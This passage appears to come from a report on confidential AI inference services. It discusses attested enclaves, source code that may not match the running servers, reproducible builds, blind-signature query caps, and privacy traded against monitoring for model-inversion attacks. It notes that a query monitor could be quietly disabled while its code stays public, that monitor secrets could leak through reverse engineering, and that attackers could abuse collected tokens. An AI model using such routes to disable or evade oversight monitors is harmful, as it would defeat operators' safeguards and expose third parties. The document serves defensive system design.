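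Published code can still give a false picture of how a service behaves. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple releases only part of the source code and that outsiders can't rebuild the programs to confirm that they match it. The published source includes a check of the long-lived token's signature, but in their tests the servers accepted tokens that should have failed it. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in the source, a setting that by default lets a request continue when the check fails. The teams disagree about how much the servers check, since Dittmar and colleagues saw them reject an entirely blank token. A query monitor could be switched off in the same way while its code remained public.

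Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that anyone can reproduce, so that each party can compile the source and check that the result matches the published program. Every build step, including packaging the enclave image, has to give identical output each time. Where this isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the program with the source.

Attackers can read published code too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting the model owner's secrets in the enclave image, because reverse engineering can expose them. Any secret values that a monitor relies on, such as the random numbers in Lee and colleagues' hashing, would have to reach the enclave after attestation, the same way the key to the weights does.

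### Privacy for customers, or protection for the people in the data

Customers have good reasons to want no monitor at all. Dittmar and colleagues found that summarising an email on Apple's devices could send its text to the servers, and that the software neither told the user nor offered a setting to keep everything on the device, so people may be sending private letters to a server without having decided to. Chrapek and colleagues mention companies that banned language models at work because they feared for their confidential data. Keeping no history of queries also prevents it from leaking in two ways that Apple describes in ordinary cloud services, where a new software version can start logging sensitive data by accident and criminals seek out administrators' passwords to get at stored data.

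Operators answer that anonymity also protects abusers. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker could collect other people's tokens and use the service while its privacy protections hide the abuse. The operator pays for every answer, so it has to ration them. Inversion can also harm third parties such as Anna, who may never have used the service that exposes her face. She gains nothing from its customers' privacy, and she can't consent to the risk.

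Her interest justifies a strict query cap more easily than it justifies monitoring. A cap doesn't require anyone to read queries, and the blind-signature scheme can enforce it even on customers the operator can't name. A stored history reduces every customer's privacy to support a monitor that hasn't yet been tested against inversion. Keeping that history is easiest to defend in a service like the company's own door camera, where the company chose the customers, told them about the monitor and trained the model on their faces.
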